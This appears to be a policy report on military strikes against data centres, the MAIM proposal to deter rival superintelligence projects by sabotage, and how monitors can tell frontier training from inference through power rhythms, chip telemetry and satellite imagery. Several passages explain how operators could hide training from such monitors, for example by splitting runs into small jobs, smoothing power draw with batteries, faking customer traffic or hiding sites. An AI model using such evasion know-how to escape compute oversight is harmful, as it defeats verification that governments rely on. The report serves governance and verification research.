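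Milanovic and Schmitt (2026), in *Data Centers as Military Objectives*, examine the justifications that both countries gave. According to ANNA News (2026), a pro-Kremlin outlet, they think Ukraine's strikes may violate the law of war because Ukraine has not provided evidence that the sites had a military use. The outlet has an obvious interest in that finding, and its summary leaves out their assessment of Russia's strikes. But the reported view is consistent with what Schmitt wrote about the Wildberries warehouses in July, and it seems right based on the public record. The same reasoning applies to Russia, whose descriptions of the Kyiv sites also need evidence.

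Ukraine might have had better arguments than the one it gave. *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack* (Nowakowsky, 2026) reports that the Sasovo data centre stands on the grounds of Sasta, a machine-tool plant whose customers include the defence industry. The plant might be a military objective, in which case an attack on it could lawfully cause some damage to the data centre. But Zelensky described the data centre itself as the target, and a separate building doesn't become part of a factory by standing on its grounds.

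Ukraine could also argue that Yandex's AI machines worked for the Russian army. That would be a proper legal ground if it had evidence.

The attack on the Sberbank site is the hardest to justify, because the data centre was unfinished and not yet processing anything. Ukraine could rely only on evidence of what Russia planned to do there. Israel also attacked Iraq's Osirak reactor before it could operate, but Israel at least claimed to know what Iraq would use it for.

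### Yandex's mixed sites

Two of the Yandex sites did everyday cloud work and also housed machines for AI. Sasovo reportedly held two of the company's three supercomputers for training AI models. Vladimir held the third, Galushkin, which is among the most powerful in Russia. All three use Nvidia A100 chips, which the Council on Foreign Relations expects Russia to struggle to replace.

A rule that protected commercial data centres but allowed attacks on training sites would have had to classify Sasovo as one or the other. If any training at a site removed its protection, the rule would have allowed Ukraine to cut off thousands of cloud customers to disable two supercomputers. A developer could shield a training cluster by renting a few of its servers to shops if any commercial service were enough to protect a site. Drafters could instead set a threshold for the share of computing used for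 training, but an enemy would need inside information to measure that share.

Another option is to classify individual halls instead of whole sites. This would work better on a campus where training machines have their own building, power and cooling than at Sasovo, where the whole data centre stopped. Yandex has not disclosed whether any of the supercomputers were damaged, so outsiders cannot tell how much the strikes affected its AI work.

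But the difficulty may be smaller than these sites suggest. Together, the three have a capacity of about 115 megawatts, a small fraction of the gigawatt that a single frontier training run might soon need. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a Russian university's estimate that Russia is as much as three to five years behind the United States and China in AI. It also distinguishes ordinary cloud facilities from those that companies build specifically to train and run AI. A very large, purpose-built campus would probably be easier to recognise as an AI site, even if it also served customers. Yandex's example shows that mixed sites exist, but not that frontier developers would have to use them.

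### The threat to Stargate UAE

No attack in these accounts hit a frontier training cluster. The closest case is Iran's threat against Stargate UAE, a data centre campus under construction as part of a project involving American technology companies. The Council on Foreign Relations cites the campus, originally planned to cover ten square miles, as an example of how large the sites that train and run frontier AI can become.

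By September 2026 the project was reportedly under review after Iran's attacks in the Gulf. If the attacks and threats caused the review, Iran affected a major AI project without hitting it. A government that wanted to slow a rival's AI programme would find that useful, but there is little sign that this was Iran's aim. Iran threatened companies that make phones and printers as well as those that make AI chips, and an American-backed campus in the Emirates was an obvious target whether or not anyone planned to train a model there.

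In mid-October Iran's security chief warned that data centres and the undersea cables connected to them would become targets if the fighting resumed. Like Pakistan in the 1990s, Iran would have a reason to resist a wide non-attack norm, which would require it to give up a threat it uses as a deterrent.

### Did any attacker single out AI training?

Iran's published target lists sorted sites mainly by owner. Russia's stated grounds concerned communications, servers and intelligence. Neither distinguished training from inference.

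Whether Ukraine was targeting AI is more debatable. KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions* says Ukraine's October strikes appeared to target Russia's plans to develop AI, and a Euronews headline drew a similar connection. The choice of sites gives this some support, because within four days the campaign reached the data centres housing all three Yandex supercomputers. But it also reached a site in Kaluga with no reported supercomputer, and a social network's server farm. A campaign to disrupt Russian business would have hit much the same places, because Yandex keeps its AI machines in the same large data centres as its other services. Zelensky's explanation did not mention AI.

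Lawyers have come closer than governments to addressing when a training site becomes a target. The Intercept raised the case of an Amazon data centre in Indiana whose 500,000 chips helped to build Claude. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a specialist in international law, thought the site might be targetable if it were currently training the model for military operations, but not merely because of past training. Just Security took much the same view.

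### Did governments object?

An objection could help build a norm if it treated data centres as a class that nobody should attack. The Security Council did something similar for inspected reactors in 1981, when it described the bombing of Osirak as a threat to the whole safeguards system. A government that objects only to an enemy's attack on its own country does much less to build a norm, especially if it has carried out such attacks itself.

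Russia's digital development minister, Maksut Shadayev, called the strikes on Yandex "an unprecedented attack" and said officials were discussing how to protect the sites. His comments were about defence, and Russian forces had been bombing data centres in Kyiv only weeks earlier. CEOBS notes that European governments have also blamed Russia and its proxies for suspected sabotage of data infrastructure, including data centres. These accusations concern covert attacks on countries that are not at war, so they do not imply that data centres should be off limits in wartime.

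Although Zelensky was defending an attack, his remark about responding in kind is more useful to someone who wants a norm, because it ties Ukraine's strikes to Russia's. That leaves room for a deal in which each side spares the other's data centres. India and Pakistan made a similar deal over nuclear sites without agreeing on what the sites were for. But Zelensky did not offer to stop if Russia did, and a mutual promise to spare all data centres would protect AI training along with everything else.

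## Why would a state spare AI services but not frontier training?

No government that bombed data centres in 2026 said it wanted to stop a rival from training an AI model. The case for attacking them for that reason comes from strategists who worry about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed the best-known version, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

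Their argument starts from what other states would face if one state got superintelligence first. If that state kept control of the AI, it might develop weapons that left its rivals defenceless, even those with nuclear arsenals. If it lost control, the AI itself could threaten everyone. On this argument, other states would disable the project before it succeeded, because their survival would be at stake either way. Promises of good behaviour would not change this. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, points out that Russia would take little comfort from an American assurance that its superintelligence was only for peaceful purposes. The hope is that once every government expects its rivals to react this way, none will make a bid for dominance.

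"Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), describes a ladder of escalation against a rival's AI project. It runs from espionage through covert sabotage, overt cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres to broader hostilities, which could threaten things unrelated to AI. Bombing a data centre is therefore close to the top. A non-attack norm that covered only missiles, drones and bombs would leave the lower rungs in place, so a government could in principle accept it and still practise a milder form of MAIM.

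Threats against data centres are older than MAIM. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes a 2023 article in which Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium on frontier AI and said its members should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". That airstrike would enforce an agreement, whereas MAIM is supposed to work even without one.

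By August 2026 the idea had reached Washington's defence think tanks. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes, recommends that US policymakers run a scenario exercise on preventing China from building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match humans at a wide variety of tasks. The exercise would explore when and how Washington might intervene. According to Chinesepress.com (2026), a Chinese-language site relaying a Hong Kong newspaper report, the options Stokes discusses include military strikes on the data centres that train *and run* a Chinese AGI system. A government that feared what a finished system could do would have little reason to spare the data centres running it.

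### What MAIM would leave alone

To keep MAIM stable, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend, among other measures, that states distinguish "destabilizing AI projects" from "acceptable use". They argue that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand openness from rivals, including inspections, so that states need not rely on spying alone to decide whether an attack is justified. They hope this openness will spare data centres that "merely run consumer-facing AI services" from attack.

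A state that threatens frontier training has both a humanitarian and a selfish reason to spare AI services. The selfish reason is that a threat changes a rival's behaviour only if the rival gains something by complying. A government that expected to lose its commercial data centres whatever it did would have no reason to hold back its most dangerous project. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to tie their threats to especially risky ways of developing AI, so that rivals switch to safer ones. This works only if rivals believe they won't be attacked for using the safer methods.

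Hendrycks and colleagues also advise states to build large AI data centres far from cities, as missile silos were placed in remote areas during the Cold War, to keep cities out of the crossfire if there is an attack. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate over MAIM, Delaney adds that a site should be separate from critical military and civilian infrastructure, because an attack on an isolated site would kill fewer people and be less likely to escalate.

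The same reasoning implies a drawback to remote siting, because a government will find an attack easier to order if it would kill few people. The workers inside would still be in danger, and as UNIDIR notes, civilian staff keep their protection under the law of war unless they take a direct part in hostilities. If Anyone Builds It's *Article V Chip Consolidation*, part of a draft treaty against superintelligence, would gather AI chips into declared facilities, where other countries could monitor them and, if a member kept violating the treaty, destroy them more easily. The draft treats these facilities as dangerous but deliberately does not require governments to put them away from population centres.

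### Projects and buildings

"Destabilizing" and "acceptable" describe a project's purpose, while "training" and "inference" describe what the chips in a building are doing. These two distinctions divide projects differently in the case most central to MAIM, although people who discuss MAIM often treat them as the same.

"Superintelligence Strategy" gives as its main example of a destabilizing project an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research and development with no human involvement. MIRI quotes Hendrycks describing it as thousands of AIs doing fully automated research. Running those AIs would be inference, although their research would presumably include training runs. A rule that protected every inference data centre could therefore protect much of the project that MAIM is meant to stop. Conversely, a company that trains a small model to sort customer emails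 is doing training, but no state would go to war over it.

"Spare inference, attack training" only roughly describes what Hendrycks and colleagues propose. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues instead limits the size of training runs in FLOP, which the parties would check by tracking AI chips. A FLOP limit does not require anyone to judge a rival's motives, but it would not by itself catch recursive AI self-improvement that relied mainly on running existing models.

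### Where the law of war points the other way

The same building can be a target under MAIM but not under the law of war, or the reverse. MAIM's test is whether a project could make a rival dominant, while the legal test is whether an object contributes to the enemy's military action or the enemy intends it to.

| What the data centre is doing | Under MAIM | Under the law of war, once fighting has begun |
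|---|---|---|
| Running a chatbot for the public | Spare it | Civilian object |
| Running an army's targeting system on a finished model | No particular reason to attack it | Military objective |
| Training a frontier model for civilian customers | Disable it if it is part of a bid for dominance | Civilian object, unless there is reliable evidence of intended military use |
| Running thousands of automated AI researchers for a private company | Disable it | Probably a civilian object |
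| Training a modest logistics model for an army | No particular reason to attack it | Military objective |

Even when the last column says "military objective", the attacker must still respect proportionality and take precautions.

The second row would make the strategic line hard to turn into a treaty. If the treaty gave special protection to all inference, an army could run its targeting software under that protection, which its enemies would refuse to accept. The drafters would need an exception for military use like the one in Article 56 of Additional Protocol I, and the parties would then argue about how much military use was enough to trigger it.

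The third row would be a problem for MAIM's supporters. A treaty that left frontier training clusters out of its protection would not make them lawful targets, just as Article 56 does not make enrichment plants lawful targets by leaving them out. States would have to change the general rule on military objectives to make attacks on the clusters legal, and a government that trains frontier models itself would be unlikely to agree.

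### A strike in peacetime

MAIM mostly concerns attacks between countries that are not yet at war, so the law on resort to force would apply first. To bomb a training cluster on another country's territory, a government would need a valid claim of self-defence or authorisation from the Security Council, where both the United States and China have a veto. The UN Charter also forbids *threats* of force. A government that publicly promised to bomb a rival's cluster might therefore break the Charter before attacking, and MAIM depends on threats of this kind. The law is less clear on actions short of bombing. Lawyers do not usually treat espionage as a use of force, and whether a cyberattack counts depends largely on its effects.

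Hendrycks and Khoja justify threats of sabotage as self-defence. Researchers at the think tank RAND had called such threats "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a bid for total dominance is the coercive act and can be considered an act of war, and that threatening to sabotage it only preserves the balance of power.

This may reasonably describe how a frightened government would see things, but it is a weak legal argument, because training a model is not an armed attack. Israel made a similar argument for bombing Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. The Security Council unanimously rejected it, even though a reactor about to start is a more definite danger than a model whose abilities nobody can predict.

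Hendrycks and Khoja expect opinion to change as officials come to understand superintelligence. They point out that mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side dares to strike first, would have sounded absurd in 1930. They could be right about opinion, but states built and accepted nuclear arsenals without ever agreeing that they could bomb one another's. The nuclear precedent therefore supports deterrence more than it supports preventive strikes.

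### Unclear thresholds

Most published criticism of MAIM is about whether it would work, not whether it would be legal. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, compare it with nuclear deterrence. Governments can recognise a nuclear launch, but AI development has no event that is as unmistakable. If the United States approaches superintelligence in many small steps, China may never judge any single step to be worth a war.

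MIRI adds that developers cannot easily separate dangerous abilities from useful ones. A model that is better at programming is probably also better at AI research, whether or not its developer wanted that. Models can also become more capable after their initial training, as developers refine them and connect them to other software, so an inspection during training could miss what the model will later be able to do. As with enrichment plants, the fear is that the step from acceptable use to a decisive advantage might be very short. MIRI gives the example of a system that writes software on its own, which its owner could use to make a cyberweapon capable of disabling a nuclear arsenal.

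Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an intelligence recursion is a usable threshold. They say that in most projections it would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to react. They also deny that deterrence needs exact thresholds. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested that threat by taking down the US power grid. Delaney similarly argues that Russia is restrained by not knowing exactly which aerial intrusion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft. If talks fail to make a threshold clear, Hendrycks and Khoja think a mild act of sabotage could do so.

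Vague threats can probably deter, as the proposal claims, but vagueness is a much bigger problem for its other half, which is to leave acceptable AI alone. A government can fear crossing a line without knowing exactly where it is. But a company deciding where to put a commercial data centre, or an officer listing places not to bomb, needs to know which side of the line a particular building is on.

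### Poor visibility

A clear threshold would not help much if rivals could not see when someone crossed it. Wildeford and Delaney worry that states could hide AI projects underground or spread them over many sites. Even if a project stayed in the open, outsiders might not be able to tell how dangerous it was.

Inspections could help, but MIRI thinks the argument for getting them is circular. Under MAIM, a state uses the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. But the threat is credible only if the state can tell when its rival has crossed the line, and it may need inspections to do that. The only solution MIRI sees, short of war, is to threaten things the attacker can observe, such as harmless AI projects or assets unrelated to AI. That would undermine efforts to protect AI services, because the attacker would be threatening them to learn about the training clusters.

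Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states can start with espionage. They describe security at most AI companies as remarkably lax and expect intelligence agencies to learn a lot about rivals' projects. Formal verification could come later, once states had a strong enough reason to accept it. This breaks the circle, at least while the companies remain easy to spy on. But a government would have trouble justifying a strike with intelligence it could not publish, and the owner would almost certainly say that the building ran ordinary commercial services.

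MIRI would prefer to draw the line earlier, for example at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Rivals could monitor these more easily than a model's abilities. MIRI accepts that this would delay some of AI's benefits. An earlier line would also make it hard again to separate AI services from frontier training, because large commercial services need advanced chips and concentrated computing too.

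### Would sabotage stop a project or start a war?

Even a well-aimed attack might achieve little. MIRI points to Stuxnet, a computer worm used against Iran's enrichment programme, which probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. The essay also describes war games in which players acting for the United States and China regularly sabotage each other's AI projects. This slows both sides down, but the essay's author had not seen a game in which it halted AI development.

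Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. In an earlier RAND critique, which the essay draws on, he and two colleagues warned that each side would watch the other's research with near-paranoia, producing a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". MAIM also rewards both racing and striking early, because a state that reached superintelligence before its rival acted might be able to block the attack.

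The other danger is retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the US government said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A Chinese cyberattack, on the middle rungs of the escalation ladder, might therefore risk nuclear war before China had fired a missile, and China might decide that American dominance was the lesser danger.

Hendrycks and Khoja believe that critics blame MAIM for the dangers of the race itself. States would fear a rival's superintelligence even if nobody had proposed MAIM, and a state with no other way to stop it might start a preventive war. Talks about thresholds and a known order of escalation would at least make its actions easier to predict. They also think delay is useful. A rival that had to protect its project against sabotage would have less money for research, and if it ignored every warning, it would reveal its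 intentions.

Proponents of MAIM compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force, but the comparison is less reassuring than they suggest. The strikes damaged Iran's enrichment plants and also left inspectors knowing less about its uranium. Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate, whereas China and the United States do.

Delaney estimates the probability of each step in the argument, taking the United States as the leader and China as the potential attacker. Delaney gives about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to be almost completely disempowered if only the United States had superintelligence, a 60 per cent chance that China would then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attacks, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM describes what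 will happen. The figures are one researcher's judgement, and multiplying them treats the three steps as largely independent, although Delaney acknowledges that China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to hit back. Delaney also regards physical strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects as far outside current international norms, while cyberattacks are already normal.

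### The case for protecting training clusters too

Mazarr proposes the reverse of MAIM, with the United States and China formally committing not to pre-empt each other's AI progress. The proposal concerns national policy and does not mention types of facilities, but it would cover frontier training clusters because a pre-emptive attack would target them. It comes closest in this debate to a non-attack norm without an exception for training.

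The argument against an exception is that governments could always use it to justify war. Nobody can say exactly when a rival's training becomes intolerable, so each government would have to decide for itself, probably with poor intelligence and in a crisis. William Hartung, an arms analyst at a Washington non-profit, made a similar objection to Stokes's paper. According to Chinesepress.com, he said it would be extremely reckless to strike Chinese data centres over how China might use them in future, and that this could start a war between two nuclear powers.

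Mazarr's proposal depends on a different forecast from that of Hendrycks and colleagues, who fear a sudden leap that would leave other states no time to catch up. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no single training run would give a country lasting dominance. CNAS also doubts that AGI would automatically make a country dominant, because the country would still have to turn it into wealth and military power. If Mazarr's forecast is right, a rival's cluster is not dangerous enough to justify the risk of bombing it. If it is wrong, the commitment would require governments to hold back when they most wanted to act, and many would probably break it.

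Mazarr accepts that the United States and China trust each other too little for promises to be enough, and so also proposes better intelligence, continued investment to avoid falling behind, and above all resilience, so that neither side could gain much by attacking. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience, partly because it would not disrupt American technological progress.

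Mazarr counts hiding, dispersing and hardening AI facilities as part of resilience. Hendrycks and Khoja, by contrast, want projects to remain visible and vulnerable to rivals, and warn that hardening them could look like a drastic escalation. If states followed Mazarr's advice, attackers would know less about what each data centre did, so a norm that sorted data centres by their work would become very hard to apply.

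A promise to leave all AI facilities alone, like the India-Pakistan pact on nuclear sites, would avoid that difficulty. But it would also protect the clusters that some governments fear most, and a government that agreed with Hendrycks and colleagues about the danger would probably refuse to make such a promise.

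## Can a training cluster be told apart from an inference data centre?

Satellite images show roughly how much computing power an AI data centre has, but not whether its chips are training a model or running one. To learn that, an outsider needs instruments at the site or inside it. In 2026, researchers found that several such instruments distinguished training from inference well when nobody was trying to disguise the work. But the distinction now matters less, because developers build new models partly by running existing ones.

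| Feature | Frontier training cluster | Commercial inference data centre | Who can see it | Value as a sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Advanced AI chips | Often the same chips | People with access | Weak |
| Links between chips | Fast across the whole cluster | Fast within smaller groups of chips | People with access | Fair, but shows what a site could do, not what it is doing |
| Power draw over time | Swings about once a second | Irregular | Anyone with a meter at the site | Good in early tests |
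| Outside network traffic | Light, if the run stays on one site | Constant exchange with customers | Network operators and spies | Unproven |
| Size | Very large | Any size, including very large | Anyone with satellite images | Good for capacity, poor for use |
| Location | Wherever there is enough power | Sometimes nearer to customers | Anyone | Weak |

### What outsiders can see

Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research group tracks AI data centres, lists three features that together distinguish them from warehouses and factories: cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. The researchers count the cooling units and measure their fans to estimate how much heat the site can remove, and from that how much power its computers draw. At a Google building in Omaha, this gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts,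 almost exactly what a permit document implied. The power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80 per cent of the time.

The method misses some sites. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious cooling fans outside. On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI put its coverage at 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 per cent. Even after analysing a site thoroughly, the group sometimes cannot tell who uses the computers or what share each customer has, because rental deals are often secret.

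Satellite images also show construction better than activity, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. In April 2025, images of a site at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates showed that the steel structures were incomplete, contrary to the builder's announcement. Images of a half-built hall may reveal how many rows of racks it will hold. But once the roof is on, an observer sees little more than parked cars, which show only that staff are probably there.

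Location doesn't help much either. Inference services benefit from being close to their customers, because distance adds delay, while a training run can be anywhere with enough power. But the Modern War Institute reports that companies plan 67 per cent of new US data centres for rural areas, where energy is cheaper. The operator EdgeCore describes the different needs of training and inference in *AI Inference vs. Training*, then advertises its sites as suitable for both. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that a cluster's location also doesn't show who is using it, because many customers reach these machines remotely through the cloud.

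### What takes access

Someone inside either kind of data centre would find much the same chips. Epoch AI believes that most frontier training runs use 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, whereas inference is more likely to use a coarser format such as 4-bit integers. Memory and the links between chips also matter a lot for inference, so a company that only wanted to serve customers might buy different hardware. But these are differences of degree, and a chip suited to one job can usually do the other.

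The links between chips are more informative. A training run on 100,000 chips has to keep combining their results, so it needs fast connections across the whole cluster. A company serving customers can run many separate copies of a model, each on a small group of chips that rarely needs to communicate with the others. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), traffic inside a single server may not reveal the difference, because both kinds of work spread a model over several chips. An inspector would learn more from the cables between racks and between halls. A site without fast links there would probably be poorly suited to a frontier training run, but a site with them could do either job.

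Network traffic entering and leaving the site might also help tell the two apart. An inference data centre constantly exchanges requests and answers with its customers, while a training run on a single site needs little from outside once its data has arrived. But a site that does both would also have customer traffic, and an operator could generate fake requests. This sign would be most useful at a very large site with almost no customer traffic, because a claim that the site was used for commercial inference would be hard to believe.

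The most promising sign is how power use changes from second to second. In each step of a typical large training run, all the chips calculate at high power and then exchange results, which takes less power. This cycle repeats about once a second. Inference lacks this steady rhythm because requests arrive at irregular times and the mix of work keeps changing.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for this rhythm in simulated readings from a meter on a facility's main power supply. From five minutes of readings, taken at least twice a second, their method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs whose operators made no attempt to hide them, with false alarms in 1 per cent of cases. This is encouraging, but they had no measurements from a real facility and had to model inference themselves. They also acknowledge that some inference is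 rhythmic, such as large batches of queued work, and that a big enough battery between the chips and the meter could smooth the signal away. The method does not cover training in which the chips don't work in step.

For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models it had not seen before. The clearest sign of training was the moment when the chip updated the model's weights.

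*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) instead uses readings from the chips themselves, such as temperature, power and memory use. Its classifier was 98.2 per cent accurate at identifying training across nine types of chip. It wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of other work as training, an error rate that might be acceptable for choosing sites to inspect but not for choosing bombing targets.

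In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded what a chip's permitted work looked like and flagged everything else. On a single chip, this method caught at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained training.

Operators who try to hide training can defeat each of these methods some of the time, though doing so often makes the training slower or less efficient. Power readings are also better at showing what kind of work a site is doing than how much. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found that such readings alone only weakly constrain estimates of how much computation a site has done. A monitor might therefore know that a site was training something without knowing whether it was a frontier model.

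All of these instruments have to be on or near the equipment, and the chips' own readings are of little use if the operator can tamper with them. A government could get this access under an agreement, but probably would not have it when choosing targets in a rival's territory.

### How many chips does a frontier run need?

The size of a training run depends on how many chips it uses, how fast they are and how long they work:

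total FLOP = chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of the chips' rated speed that the run actually achieves. Suppose that a developer uses 100,000 chips, each rated at 10^15 FLOP per second, at 40 per cent utilisation for 90 days. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the total is:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

That would have been close to the frontier in 2025. Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimates took more than 10^26 FLOP to train. Epoch AI's estimate for Claude Opus 4, which it marks as speculative, is 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. As of July 2026, its largest estimate was about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for Grok 4.

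Grok 4 came out in July 2025, however, and the computation used to train frontier models has been growing about fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest training runs of late 2026 would use about ten times as much computation as Grok 4's. A run that big would need about 1.6 million of the chips in the example for 90 days, or half as many if each chip ran at 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second, which is roughly what Nvidia's 2022 H100 can do in 8-bit arithmetic.

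Suppose an operator has a million of the example's chips serving customers. It could do the 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP run with a tenth of them, if the links between them are fast enough, and keep serving customers with the rest. Companies already operate on this scale. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using computing capacity equal to about 1.7 million H100s, spread over several sites. That year, the company split its computing roughly evenly between inference and research and development, which includes training.

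Satellites would not reveal such a switch. A tenth of a site's chips is well within the error of the power estimates, and the cooling equipment would look the same. The operator could instead use 50,000 chips for 180 days. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a similar problem with inspecting the jobs themselves. Large training runs stand out because they occupy thousands of chips for many days, but an operator who controls the whole site can split one into smaller jobs that look innocent.

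### Reinforcement learning

Developers use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason. A model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and the developer's software adjusts the model to make higher-scoring attempts more likely. Only the adjustment is training in the narrow sense. Producing the attempts is inference, and it can take up most of the chips' time.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) explains why. Adjusting a model takes about twice as many operations as running it on the same text. But a model writes its attempts piece by piece, and the chips spend much of that time waiting for data from memory, so writing the attempts takes more chip-hours than adjusting the model.

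The clearest figures come from INTELLECT-2, a model that the company Prime Intellect trained in this way on more than 800 scattered groups of computers. The system discarded sets of attempts from which the model could learn nothing, so it had to generate many more than it used. The machines doing inference used four times as much computing as those doing the training. INTELLECT-2 was small by the standards of the leading developers, whose ratio may be quite different.

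In a run like this, a norm that protected inference would protect four-fifths of the computing that went into the new model. The power and telemetry tests would presumably classify the machines that wrote the attempts, correctly, as doing inference. These machines can be far from the rest because they can work with a copy of the model that is a few updates old. An attacker could still interrupt the run by destroying the machines that adjusted the model, but the operator could move that work to some of the other chips if they were suitable and well enough connected.

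### Training across several sites

A developer can also split a training run across data centres. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), by Kryś, Sharma and Egan, calls a run "distributed" if one organisation coordinates several distant sites, and "decentralised" if it has no such central control.

Large companies already do the first kind. Kryś and colleagues give GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as examples. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini model across several data centres, though it is unclear how many or how far apart. It also quotes an industry analyst who said Microsoft had signed deals worth over $10 billion with fibre companies to connect its sites.

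The main obstacle to training a model across many sites is communication. In the simplest method, every site has to share its changes to the model after each step. Epoch AI calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek v3 this way over home internet connections would take about 5,000 years. A newer method, DiLoCo, lets each site take up to 500 steps before sharing, with only a small loss of quality. The loss increases with the number of separate groups of computers. Going from one group to eight is like losing a third of the training computation, and with 10,000 groups a developer might need six times as much computation to get the same result.

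These methods make it possible to train a model on thousands of small machines over the internet, which would be very hard to monitor or attack. But the largest such runs by late 2025 had used about a thousandth of the computation of the leading models. Their computation was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the leading models, so they would take more than five years to catch up even if both trends continued. Epoch AI thinks catching up is technically feasible but doubts that the people running these projects can gather enough chips this decade.

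A run across a handful of large sites is much more realistic. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites spanning thousands of kilometres, but expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first. Each of the dozen sites would still be large enough to find, but an outsider could no longer judge a site by its own size, because a medium-sized data centre might be a twelfth of a frontier cluster. Heavy traffic between one company's sites would be a clue, although DiLoCo and similar methods reduce that traffic too.

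### Inference that builds the next model

Developers increasingly use finished models to do AI research. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, which write and test software largely on their own, was doubling roughly every month in October 2026. Use is measured here by what it would cost at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. That rate cannot last very long, but it shows how quickly inference can become part of a developer's research.

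Models also generate training data for other models. Prime Intellect's SYNTHETIC-2 project, for example, ran existing models on scattered computers and collected their output. As with coding agents, the chips do the same kind of work they would do for a paying customer. The difference is where the output goes, which no power meter or satellite can detect. To find out, an outsider would need to see the operator's records and trust them.

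Final training runs are also a smaller part of AI development than the term "training cluster" suggests. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used most of its 2024 research and development computing for research and experiments. Destroying the cluster running the final training would set a developer back, but much of the work behind the model would have happened earlier and perhaps elsewhere.

### The largest sites are still few and visible

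Very few data centres could train a frontier model on their own. In Epoch AI's figures from June 2026, only four of the sites it tracked exceeded the equivalent of 500,000 H100s, all in the United States: Amazon's New Carlisle site, Meta's Prometheus, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 and the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Colossus 2 has since become the largest. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger, China, at 7 per cent of Colossus 2's.

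The record size for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The next record-setting sites will be just as hard to hide because, as Epoch AI notes, a company cannot easily conceal the enormous chillers that keep billions of dollars' worth of equipment from overheating.

Size gives outsiders a fairly reliable way to rule sites out. Most of the world's data centres are far too small to train a frontier model alone, and a government could see that without sending an inspector. Size can also show that a frontier training run could happen at a site, but not that one is happening. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor as users of Colossus 2, and a site with several users may be training models and serving customers at once, as two of the Yandex sites did on a much smaller scale.

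Ruling out small sites also becomes less safe as developers learn to combine them. The five leading AI developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing, according to Epoch AI, which leaves a great deal of capacity outside their control that someone could combine. Sites below 100 megawatts, which are the hardest to find, could add up to a significant share. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that data centres would also be hard to find by satellite if a government had put them underwater or otherwise hidden them.

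These are mostly reasons to expect the difference to fade in future. A developer that wants the most capable model as soon as possible still has good reason to put as many chips as it can in one place, because splitting a training run across sites makes it less efficient. A government that expected an attack might accept that inefficiency.

### How quickly can a site change its use?

A single chip can switch between inference and training in seconds. In Kimpson's experiment, one chip alternated between the two, with bursts of training lasting from about five seconds to four minutes. The chip could also keep both programs running and share its time between them.

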